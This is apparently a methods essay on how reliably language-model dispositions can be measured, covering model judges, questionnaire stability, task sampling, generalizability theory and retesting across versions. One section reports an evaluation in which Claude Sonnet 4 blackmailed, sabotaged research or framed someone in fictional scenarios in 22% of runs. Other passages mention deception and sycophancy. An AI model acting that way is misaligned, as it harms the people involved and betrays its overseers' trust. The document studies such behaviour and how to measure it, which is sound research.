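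A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. When Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. A judge's strictness can therefore depend heavily on its instructions. Leniency also makes agents harder to compare, because a judge that passes 96% of conversations leaves little room for agents' scores to differ.

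Im's simplest scorer used no model. It checked whether the records changed when the task called for a change and stayed the same when it didn't. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 correct conversations. But someone has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change, and the check doesn't test whether a change was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions about the records that the annotators found. In 25 of those 29, the agent had made an expected change wrongly or at the wrong time.

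Model judges do much better on narrow questions. *SLR-Eval* (2026) had them check software specifications against concrete criteria, and judges agreed with people about as well (kappa 0.74) as two people agreed with each other (0.75). The corresponding kappas were 0.71 and 0.76 for a list of undesirable behaviours in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked a judge only which of two actions a reply recommended. The judge was right in all 100 cases they checked by hand, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%.

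Researchers studying planning would therefore do better to ask a judge whether the agent listed its steps before acting than whether it planned well. They then have to show that listing steps is a sign of good planning.

### How far questionnaire answers move

Early studies often gave a model a personality questionnaire once and reported the scores. In *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models in 2,500 settings each. They judged the answers to the Big Five Inventory, a standard human questionnaire, to be satisfactorily consistent. But other researchers at the time found that rephrasing the prompt could give the same model an almost opposite profile.

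*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of the problem, called PERSIST. The study used the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory and 27 more about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The abstract mentions 25 open-source models, but the main tests cover 23. Further models, including two from Anthropic, were used only in the tests of reasoning. Most tests ran at temperature 0, with 250 runs per condition. The models received the statements one at a time, usually with their earlier answers still in context.

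| What the researchers changed | Effect on the spread of a model's answers to the same statement |
|---|---|
| Order of the statements (250 random orders) | Standard deviation above 0.3 points on the 5-point scale, even in the largest models |
| Model size | Smaller spread in larger models |
| Phrasing (100 versions of each statement) | Larger spread than reordering alone in the 4 models above 50 billion parameters, no clear difference in the 19 smaller ones |
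| Earlier answers left in view | Smaller spread in the 4 large models, much larger in the 19 smaller ones |
| Reasoning before answering | Larger spread in most models |
| Statements rewritten to suit AI models | No clear change |

The results are good evidence about the four large models tested but weak evidence about large models in general. The paper reports p-values below 0.01 for these four models as a group, but its test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.125 from four observations. The calculation must have used a smaller unit than the model, probably the individual statement.

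A model that answers 4 in nine out of ten orderings and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five trait score averages about nine statements, so if the answers shifted independently, its standard deviation would be only about 0.1. But the shifts may well be related, because all the statements in a run share the same order and an early answer can influence later ones. The size of the shifts is also hard to interpret at temperature 0, because a slight change in probability can flip an answer from 3 to 4.

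Whether this much movement matters depends on how far apart the models' true trait scores are. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a reliability of 0.96, and noise of 0.3 gives 0.74. Tosato and colleagues don't report this reliability. Their suggestion that current models lack the "architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency" goes well beyond their data, which concern how models describe themselves. Their results do support varying the order and wording in questionnaire studies, because repeating one fixed version leaves out a source of error.

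### Internal consistency and attenuation

A questionnaire usually has several statements about each trait, so researchers can check whether the answers to them correlate, usually with Cronbach's alpha. When the answers have similar variances, alpha follows the same formula as the reliability of the average of several raters' scores, with k as the number of statements and r as the average correlation between the answers.

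Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. Factor analysis reduced 240 of these to five scales. Their alphas range from 0.930 to 0.974, far above the usual minimum of 0.70. On the ten-item boldness scale, an alpha of 0.930 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.57.

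A long scale can have a high alpha even when its items correlate weakly. The responsiveness scale has 29 items, so an average correlation of only 0.2 between them would give an alpha of 0.88. Items can also correlate for reasons other than the trait being measured. A model that tends to agree with any statement will answer similarly worded items alike, whatever they are about.

Unreliable scores make a real relationship look weaker, as Charles Spearman showed in 1904:

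observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

On Contreras's verbosity scale, for example, two halves of the 30 administrations correlated at 0.994, which serves as the reliability of the self-reports. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of 0.31. Even if self-reports and behaviour matched perfectly, the expected correlation between self-reports and ratings would be only about 0.56, the square root of 0.994 × 0.31. Contreras observed a correlation of 0.40, and dividing it by 0.56 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.71.

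This correction adds no information. The 95% interval around the observed 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, although no correlation can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both scorers favour enthusiastic replies, for instance, the observed correlation may be too high.

When both measures are reliable, noise can't explain a low correlation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older judge models scored 300 responses three times each. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97% of responses, and the other did so for 92%. The average of nine human raters had a reliability of 0.996. But the judges' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34.

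### Self-descriptions against behaviour

To test whether the questionnaire predicted behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 everyday requests, five times each. Three model judges rated the 2,500 replies, each skipping those from its own developer's models. Human raters gave 906 ratings, typically 37 per model, to a sample of 300 replies.

The reliability of the human ratings is the correlation, across the 25 models, between two random halves of each model's ratings, adjusted for the full number of ratings. The ceiling in the table is the expected correlation with self-reports if the true correlation were 1.

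| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and judges | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

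Self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human ratings correlated with judges' ratings at 0.51, so they contained a signal that a good questionnaire could have picked up. Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report score for guardedness was slightly below the average model's, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average.

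Self-reports also diverge from behaviour in people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review in which self-reports correlated with behavioural measures of the same trait at only about 0 to 0.20.

A score can be highly repeatable and still be a poor measure of behaviour, because any consistent difference between models raises its reliability, whatever the cause. Suppose questionnaire scores have a variance of 10, of which 1 comes from how the models behave, 8.5 from how training taught them to describe themselves and 0.5 from noise. Repeating the questionnaire would give a correlation of 0.95. The scores' correlation with perfectly measured behaviour would be √(1/10), or 0.32, and their correlation with human ratings of behaviour that have a reliability of 0.5 would be 0.22. Alpha would not reveal the problem if the habit of self-description affected every item in a scale.

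Some evidence suggests that such habits depend on the question format. Sixty of Contreras's items described a scenario and asked the model to choose among four responses. Model scores on these scenarios had an average correlation of −0.067 with scores on the direct statements for the same intended traits, so the two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways. The near-perfect reliability of the self-reports therefore applies only to the direct statements.

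Comparing a questionnaire with model judges may not expose the problem. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.042) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five scales. It could arise because models share a learned idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, the errors in the questionnaire and the model judges' ratings are related, and the attenuation formula doesn't apply.

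Taubenfeld and colleagues independently reached a similar result using 25 models and more than 2,000 situations in which a user asks for advice. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but in situations where human opinion was divided, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The models' self-ratings also often did not predict how they ranked in the advice they gave.

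Questions about a specific task may predict behaviour better than general personality questionnaires. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in a particular task. When the task followed in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (yielding to other people's opinions). Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Much of the apparent self-knowledge about sycophancy therefore seems to have depended on the model's earlier answers being in the same conversation. But these correlations compare each model with itself under different settings, so they don't show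 whether specific questions could rank models.

Contreras's behavioural measure also has a weakness. Only four of the 20 requests targeted each trait, and a request for restaurant recommendations gives a model few chances to be guarded. On the four requests aimed at guardedness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.35 instead of −0.14, though its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.62. The low average correlation is strong evidence against using these self-reports to predict ordinary chat behaviour, but weaker evidence that models' self-descriptions are unrelated to what they do when a situation calls for the trait.

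Verbosity is a partial exception. When Contreras analysed the 20 requests separately, self-reported verbosity was the only scale with a reliably positive correlation with human ratings, averaging 0.22. This scale barely correlated with the number of words the models wrote (0.12) and correlated somewhat more with how often they offered further help (0.35), so it may measure unrequested additions rather than length. Contreras suggests that models describe themselves more accurately on traits that are easy to observe and attract little approval or blame. Guardedness is also easy to observe, but training probably rewards models for sounding careful.

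One exception among five scales could also be due to chance, and the human ratings of verbosity are too noisy to show whether it is. Raising their reliability from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or roughly 330 per model.

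## How many tasks, and how different they must be

More runs reduce run noise and more ratings reduce random scoring error, but only more tasks reduce the model-by-task effect. Suppose a researcher has 100 runs per model, all in one scaffold. Of the total variance of 10 in the invented example, 5 recurs on every task in that scaffold, 3 comes from the model-by-task effect, and 2 comes from noise in runs and scoring. The reliability of a model's average depends on how the researcher divides the runs among tasks.

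| Tasks | Runs per task | Error from task effects | Error from noise | Reliability within the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The noise is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs, so spreading the runs over more tasks doesn't increase it. Repeating tasks makes sense mainly when new ones are expensive to build or when the researcher wants to measure run noise separately.

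A very large experiment can still have few tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 8,640 times in their main experiments. They tested 432 combinations of instructions, time limits, model sizes and other settings on each of four scientific tasks, with five runs per combination. That is plenty for studying how settings affect results on those tasks. But for a conclusion about scientific work in general, the sample is only four tasks, and results differed greatly between them. When estimating the redshift of galaxies, 54% of completed runs failed to clearly beat a trivial answer, compared with 0.5% when classifying DNA sequences.

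### The Spearman-Brown formula

Cross-task consistency is the correlation, across models, between scores on one task and scores on another. If its average value is r, the average over k tasks has a reliability of

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. It is the same formula used earlier for averaging raters, with tasks in place of raters. If the scores on each task are rescaled to a variance of 1, a share r of that variance is common to all the tasks, and the remaining 1 − r is specific to one task or is noise. Averaging k tasks leaves the common part at r but shrinks the rest to (1 − r) / k. Reliability is the common part divided by the total, r / (r + (1 − r) / k), and multiplying the numerator and denominator by k gives the formula.

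| Number of tasks | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The middle column uses the correlation at which Zhao and colleagues accept a behaviour as a candidate trait. At that correlation, four tasks, the number Everitt and colleagues used in their goal-directedness study, would give a reliability of 0.63.

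Reliability is easier to picture as the chance of putting two randomly chosen models in the right order. If scores follow a normal distribution and r is 0.3, that chance is 68% with one task, 79% with four, 85% with nine and 90% with 21, compared with 50% for guessing. Epstein's averages over many occasions became stable for the same reason.

Zhao and colleagues calculate r from averages over many runs, so someone who runs each task once should expect a lower correlation and will need more tasks. The formula also assumes that new tasks will differ from each other as much as the old ones did.

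### Variants of one environment

A researcher can easily turn one environment into hundreds of tasks by changing the number of blocks in the stacking task, their heights or the wording of the request. But the variants all have the same tools, kind of feedback and scoring rule, so a model's peculiar reaction to any of these will recur in all of them. A model prone to repeating the measuring command, for example, will probably do so whether there are 5 blocks or 50.

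Suppose scores on two variants of one environment correlate at 0.7, while scores in two different environments correlate at 0.3. Of a total variance of 1, a general model effect then accounts for 0.3, a model-by-environment effect for 0.4, and everything that changes from variant to variant for the other 0.3. Twenty tasks can have very different value for a claim about the general trait:

| Environments | Variants of each | Reliability for the general trait |
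|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 |

A researcher who had only this environment would see correlations of 0.7 among its twenty variants, apply the Spearman-Brown formula and report a reliability of 0.98. That figure is correct for a claim about this environment. For the general claim, the variants are equivalent to about 1.7 separate environments, and adding more variants could not raise that above 1.75. Questionnaire items and benchmark questions that share a format have the same problem.

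Whether two tasks are different enough is partly an empirical question. If results correlate much more strongly within groups of tasks than between them, the number of groups is a better guide to the sample size than the number of tasks. The tasks should vary in whatever the claim is meant to cover, such as the subject, the tools, the length of the job and how serious a mistake would be. Each task must also give the behaviour a chance to appear, and few of Contreras's 20 requests did this for guardedness.

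### Tasks and scaffolds in one formula

The Spearman-Brown formula handles one source of error at a time. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, handles several at once. In this theory, a facet is any measurement condition that could have been different, such as the tasks, scaffolds or raters. The researcher first states the range of conditions the claim should cover and estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A decision study, or design study, then uses those estimates to project how reliable a different test would be, such as one with twice as many tasks.

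Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Their main results come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a platform developed at Princeton, with 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The 1,117 tasks include searching the web, solving programming problems, reproducing results from scientific papers and handling airline customers. The other 13 benchmarks support only the finding about pooling, described below.

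Each run either succeeds or fails. The analysis treats the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pairing of these, and estimates a variance for each kind of effect. The data have many gaps, since only nine models appear on all nine benchmarks and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method, which starts with a loose assumption about the likely size of each variance, adjusts it to fit the data, and produces a range of plausible values. Where data are scarce, the range is wide and depends more on the starting assumption.

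For ranking models within one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + MT / T + MS / S + E / (T × S))

M, MT and MS are the variances of the model, model-by-task and model-by-scaffold effects. E is the remaining variance, including run noise. T and S are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. With a single scaffold and no model-by-scaffold effect, the expression reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula, with r equal to M / (M + MT + E).

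Task difficulty and the general quality of a scaffold don't add error when ranking models, because they raise or lower all the models' scores together. They do matter for a claim about a model's level, such as that it checks its work in most situations. When Hardy and colleagues calculated reliability for score levels instead of rankings, it was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several.

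If the claim is about fixed agents, the scaffold is part of what is being ranked. Its effects then count as real differences between agents, and the only remaining errors are those that shrink with more tasks. The table gives results for claims about models and claims about agents. The ceiling is the reliability for models with an unlimited number of similar tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fixed agents | Models | Ceiling for models |
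|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

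The two benchmarks with the most tasks, USACO and Online-Mind2Web, are both in the lower half for ranking models.

### Why unlimited tasks are not enough

The ceiling follows from the formula. As the number of tasks grows, MT / T and E / (T × S) shrink towards zero. MS / S doesn't contain T, so it stays the same, and reliability approaches

M / (M + MS / S)

A model that happens to suit a scaffold gets the same undeserved advantage on every task, so averaging over more tasks can't remove it. In the invented example, the model effect has a variance of 4 and the model-by-scaffold effect has a variance of 1, so reliability with one scaffold can't exceed 4 / 5, or 0.80, however many tasks are used. A second scaffold raises the limit to 4 / 4.5, or 0.89.

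Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, is an extreme case. Its error variance from scaffolds is about 5.5 times the variance of the model effect. With 300 tasks, scaffolds account for roughly 96% of the error, so unlimited tasks would raise reliability by only 0.005, to a ceiling of 0.153. τ-bench Airline would gain the most from unlimited tasks, 0.097, because about a third of its error comes from having only 50 tasks.

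These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models appear in 14 combinations with two scaffolds, so only one model ran in both. USACO therefore provides almost no evidence about which models suit which scaffold, and its ceiling of 0.377 must depend heavily on the starting assumption. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models ran in more than one scaffold. The evidence is stronger for CORE-Bench Hard, where 34 models appear in 56 combinations.

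Reliability also depends on which models are compared. Hardy and colleagues point out that leading models often perform similarly, which makes M small however good the benchmark is. The same test could rank a more varied group of models well.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

The ceiling of 0.892 on CORE-Bench Hard applies only to reproducing scientific papers. For a claim about agent work in general, the benchmark is just one environment, and a model may be especially good or bad at it. Hardy and colleagues fitted all nine benchmarks together, which separates out these benchmark-specific effects. The table shows their average estimates, squared to give variances, and the number each variance is divided by when a researcher averages over B benchmarks with T tasks each in S scaffolds.

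| Effect | Variance | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.61 | 1 |
| Model-by-benchmark | 0.27 | B |
| Model-by-scaffold | 0.13 | S |
| Model-by-benchmark-by-scaffold | 0.30 | B × S |
| Model-by-task | 0.77 | B × T |
| Everything left over | 3.29 | B × T × S |

If 126 tasks run in one scaffold all come from one benchmark, the error is 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30 + (0.77 + 3.29) / 126, or about 0.73, and the reliability is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.73), or 0.45. With 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks, the two benchmark effects (0.27 and 0.30) shrink to a ninth, the error falls to about 0.23, and the reliability rises to 0.73. The paper's projections, which use the full range of plausible values, are 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine, also with 126 tasks.

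More tasks from the single benchmark would raise reliability only from 0.45 to 0.46. Once the tasks come from nine benchmarks, the largest remaining source of error is the model-by-scaffold effect. By the same calculation, 504 runs per model give a reliability of 0.75 if they cover 56 tasks from each benchmark in one scaffold, but 0.88 if they cover 14 tasks from each benchmark in each of four scaffolds. The exact gain is uncertain because plausible values of the model-by-scaffold variance range from almost zero to nearly three times the estimate used here.

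Pooling helps because the benchmarks rank models so differently. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the 36 pairs of benchmarks, it averages 0.22 and ranges from −0.40 to 0.59. The average means that two benchmarks agree on about 61% of model pairs, and it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of roughly 0.34. Different scaffolds and gaps in the data probably explain some of the disagreement. Still, most people would expect tests of ability to share a strong general factor, and the correlation between these tests is close to the 0.3 in the Spearman-Brown example.

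Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, because it separates models unusually well.

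These figures all come from scores of success or failure, so applying them to dispositions is an inference. A count of how often an agent checks its work contains more information than a pass or fail, so the leftover variance might be relatively smaller. But the model-by-scaffold effect could be larger for caution than for success. The formula applies to either kind of score, but using it for dispositions requires estimating the variances from behaviour, with the same models run in several scaffolds.

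### Consistent on one task, scattered across many

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) examined behaviour directly, using 9,191 recorded runs by six agents on software problems. Three agents used commercial models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o), and three used versions of the open model Llama in a scaffold called SWE-agent.

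They described each run with twelve numbers, such as its length, the share of steps spent editing files and the share that produced errors. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the run had succeeded. Given one successful and one failed run, it rated the successful one higher 69% of the time. They used a method called SHAP to calculate how far each number had pushed a prediction up or down. They counted two runs as similar if these twelve contributions had a similar pattern, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

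| Agent | Average similarity over all runs | Average similarity on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.90 (only four tasks) |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The Llama agents were somewhat consistent when they repeated a task, but showed almost no consistency across different tasks by this measure. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that consistency within a task and consistency across tasks are separate properties. The two Claude agents did not show this separation, since they were consistent both within and across tasks.

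Any agent that adapts to its task should show some increase from the overall column to the same-task column, because a harder problem takes more steps each time. The decrease for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is odd, because runs on one task should be at least as similar as runs on different tasks when both are averaged over the same tasks with equal weight. The decrease probably arises because the same-task figure covers only the 60 tasks with three or more attempts, which may not be typical.

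The large gap between the Claude and Llama agents is hard to interpret. Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that all three Llama agents share a scaffold, so the scaffold could be responsible. The gap also disappeared when they repeated the overall comparison using the twelve original features, put on a common scale, instead of the SHAP contributions. All six agents then had similarities between 0.28 and 0.54, and the commercial models no longer scored higher. The gap therefore depends on how one fairly weak classifier weighs the features. They didn't repeat the same-task comparison this way, so we don't know whether the split in the Llama agents would also disappear.

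These results are also hard to read as evidence about traits because the measure compares an agent with itself, whereas a trait has to distinguish one model from others. If all six agents behaved identically on every task, they could all have a similarity of 1 and no trait would separate them. Conversely, an agent could take three steps on an easy task and sixty on a hard one, and still check its work more than the other agents on both. Measuring cross-task consistency in the sense used here would require ranking the agents on each task and comparing the rankings, and six agents are too few to do that precisely. The tasks were also all software problems, so even a clear result would describe only a disposition in coding.

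### When training changes only the test

Training experiments provide another kind of evidence, because researchers can change a model's behaviour on one set of tasks and see whether it changes on others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

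Training the model on thousands of generated scenarios like those in the test, with responses that avoided the unethical option, only reduced misbehaviour to 15%. When the responses also explained the model's ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

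Training created this model-by-task effect. A study with a hundred variants of the blackmail scenario would measure the retrained model very precisely and correctly rank it as better behaved on that kind of scenario, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model was better behaved in general.

Another dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, had broader effects. The model had no tools and no dilemma of its own, so the conversations looked little like the test. They produced the same improvement on the test as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. The model's advice to users and its own behavior as an agent therefore seem to share some underlying cause, at least in this model.

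Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour their earlier training included. So two models that behave similarly on the cases used in fine-tuning may behave differently on others.

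By contrast, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports broad improvements. In the study, AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which may have favoured methods with broader effects.

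These experiments compare versions of a model before and after training, so they don't show how much of the variation among released models is specific to particular tasks. They do give a reason not to rely on well-known tests. If only some developers have trained on scenarios like those in a public benchmark, the resulting difference between models will appear in every variant of that benchmark. A study of a general trait should therefore include several kinds of task that developers are unlikely to have trained on, and report whether the models rank in the same order on all of them.

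## Retesting a model over time and across versions

A trait is supposed to last, so a researcher who finds one should be able to find it again later. Psychologists check this with the test-retest method, in which they test the same people twice, usually some weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores across people. Studies of language models use "test-retest" to mean several different things. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), for example, uses the psychologists' method for its human participants, but measures a language model's stability by having it complete the questionnaire several times in the same environment.

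### Same weights, same name, successor

A fixed set of weights doesn't change with time, and unless the scaffold has a memory, the model keeps no trace of the first test and can't improve with practice. Two runs five months apart should therefore differ no more than two runs five minutes apart. Retesting the same weights measures run noise, plus any change in the software and hardware that deliver the model. If the scores agree, they are repeatable, which a trait requires, but this doesn't show that the disposition is stable over time, because it had no opportunity to change. If the scores differ by more than run noise, the measurement conditions have most likely changed. Contreras found correlations of at least 0.965 across independent runs of the same 25 models, and warns that this is not comparable to a human retest, where memory, mood and context all add noise.

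Researchers often retest a product name rather than a fixed model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change the weights, safety policies and servers behind a name without changing the name. If the two tests give similar results, this suggests that any such changes did not affect the behaviour. Different results are harder to interpret, because the researcher may have tested two different models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats stability across updates and settings as a separate kind of reliability, with no parallel in classical psychometrics.

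A successor, such as GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.2, has different weights, so it is a different subject. Its developer may have changed the training data, the network's size or the behaviour that training rewards. If the two models score alike, the developer's methods probably produce that disposition consistently, which is useful to know but is a fact about the developer. If they score differently, each may still have a stable trait, because comparing two models doesn't test whether a disposition lasts in either one.

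### Rank order and average

Even when the subjects are the same, "stable" can mean two things. Suppose four models take a test of how often they check their work, and later take it again. The table shows two invented outcomes of the retest.

| Model | First test | Retest: everyone checks more | Retest: same average, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 2 |
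| D | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 5 |

When every model checks more, the average rises from 5 to 8 but the correlation with the first test is 1. Adding a line to a shared scaffold that tells every model to double-check could cause this. In the last column, the average is unchanged but the correlation is zero, so the first test doesn't help predict which model will check more on the second. A claim about a trait depends on the rank order, but someone who needs an agent to make at least six checks cares about the level.

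Retesting one model can provide evidence that its scores stay at a similar level, but it can't show whether the model keeps its rank among other models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that the Big Five scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed stable over about four months of fortnightly testing that spanned two versions. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a similar result in which average scores were statistically unchanged after an update.

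### Questionnaires given twice

In the best-known retest study, *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) gave GPT-3 a set of human questionnaires in December 2022 and again five days later. After a reviewer asked for more models, they tested six others in June 2024, also twice, five days apart. They report that no model was updated between its two tests, so each retest used the same weights.

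An intraclass correlation measures agreement between the two dates. Here it is the share of the variance in a model's answers that comes from differences between statements and recurs on the second date. Two of the questionnaires measure conscientiousness, the BFI-2 with 12 statements and the HEXACO-100 with 16. The table gives the agreement for each, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Conscientiousness, BFI-2 | Conscientiousness, HEXACO-100 |
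|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.87 (0.61 to 0.96) | 0.24 (−0.15 to 0.61) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 (0.56 to 0.96) | 0.72 (0.37 to 0.89) |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 (−0.55 to 0.55) | 0.62 (0.20 to 0.85) |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 (0.91 to 0.99) | 0.62 (0.20 to 0.85) |
| Gemini | 0.91 (0.71 to 0.97) | 0.00 (−0.48 to 0.48) |
| Llama 3 | 0.90 (0.69 to 0.97) | 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92) |
| Mixtral | 0.86 (0.58 to 0.96) | 0.00 (−0.48 to 0.48) |

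Gemini looks almost perfectly stable on one questionnaire and completely unstable on the other, and GPT-4 shows the reverse. Llama 3 reached at least fair agreement, with an interval that excluded zero, on 17 of the 21 scales. GPT-4o did so on 16 and GPT-3.5 on 14, but GPT-4 did so on only 6 and Gemini on 5.

These figures measure how closely a model's answers to individual statements agree between the two dates, which is different from the stability of its trait score. If a model swapped its answers to two statements, agreement would fall even though its total stayed the same. If a model gave the same answer to every statement, on both dates, the coefficient would be undefined because nothing varies between statements, even though the model's answers were perfectly stable. This happened to GPT-3 and Mixtral on a scale of public self-consciousness. Each coefficient is also calculated for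 a single model, so the coefficients don't show whether the seven models kept their order.

Each coefficient rests on one set of answers per date, so random variation between runs may alone explain the low ones. Asking each model twice on the same afternoon would have shown how much disagreement to expect when almost no time has passed. Bodroža and colleagues also tested the models under different conditions, using OpenAI's developer site for most of its models, a Perplexity site for Llama 3 and Mixtral, and Google's consumer app for Gemini.

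### When the name stays and the behaviour moves

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the term "null test" for drawing two independent samples from an unchanged model and checking that the measured difference is close to zero. The nearest earlier equivalent Kaplan found is a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A 7% difference between answers collected three months apart may therefore occur even if the model has not changed.

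Kaplan also asks how to interpret a rise in misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 4,000 independent answers on each date, by the earlier formula for comparing two rates.

Some recently measured changes are far too large to be noise between runs. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured the coupling between a self-adapting agent and the model that evaluates it. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the coupling averaged 1.176 over eight repeats in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and the same dated version of GPT-4o, it was exactly zero in all eight repeats. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, citing statistical power above 99.9%.

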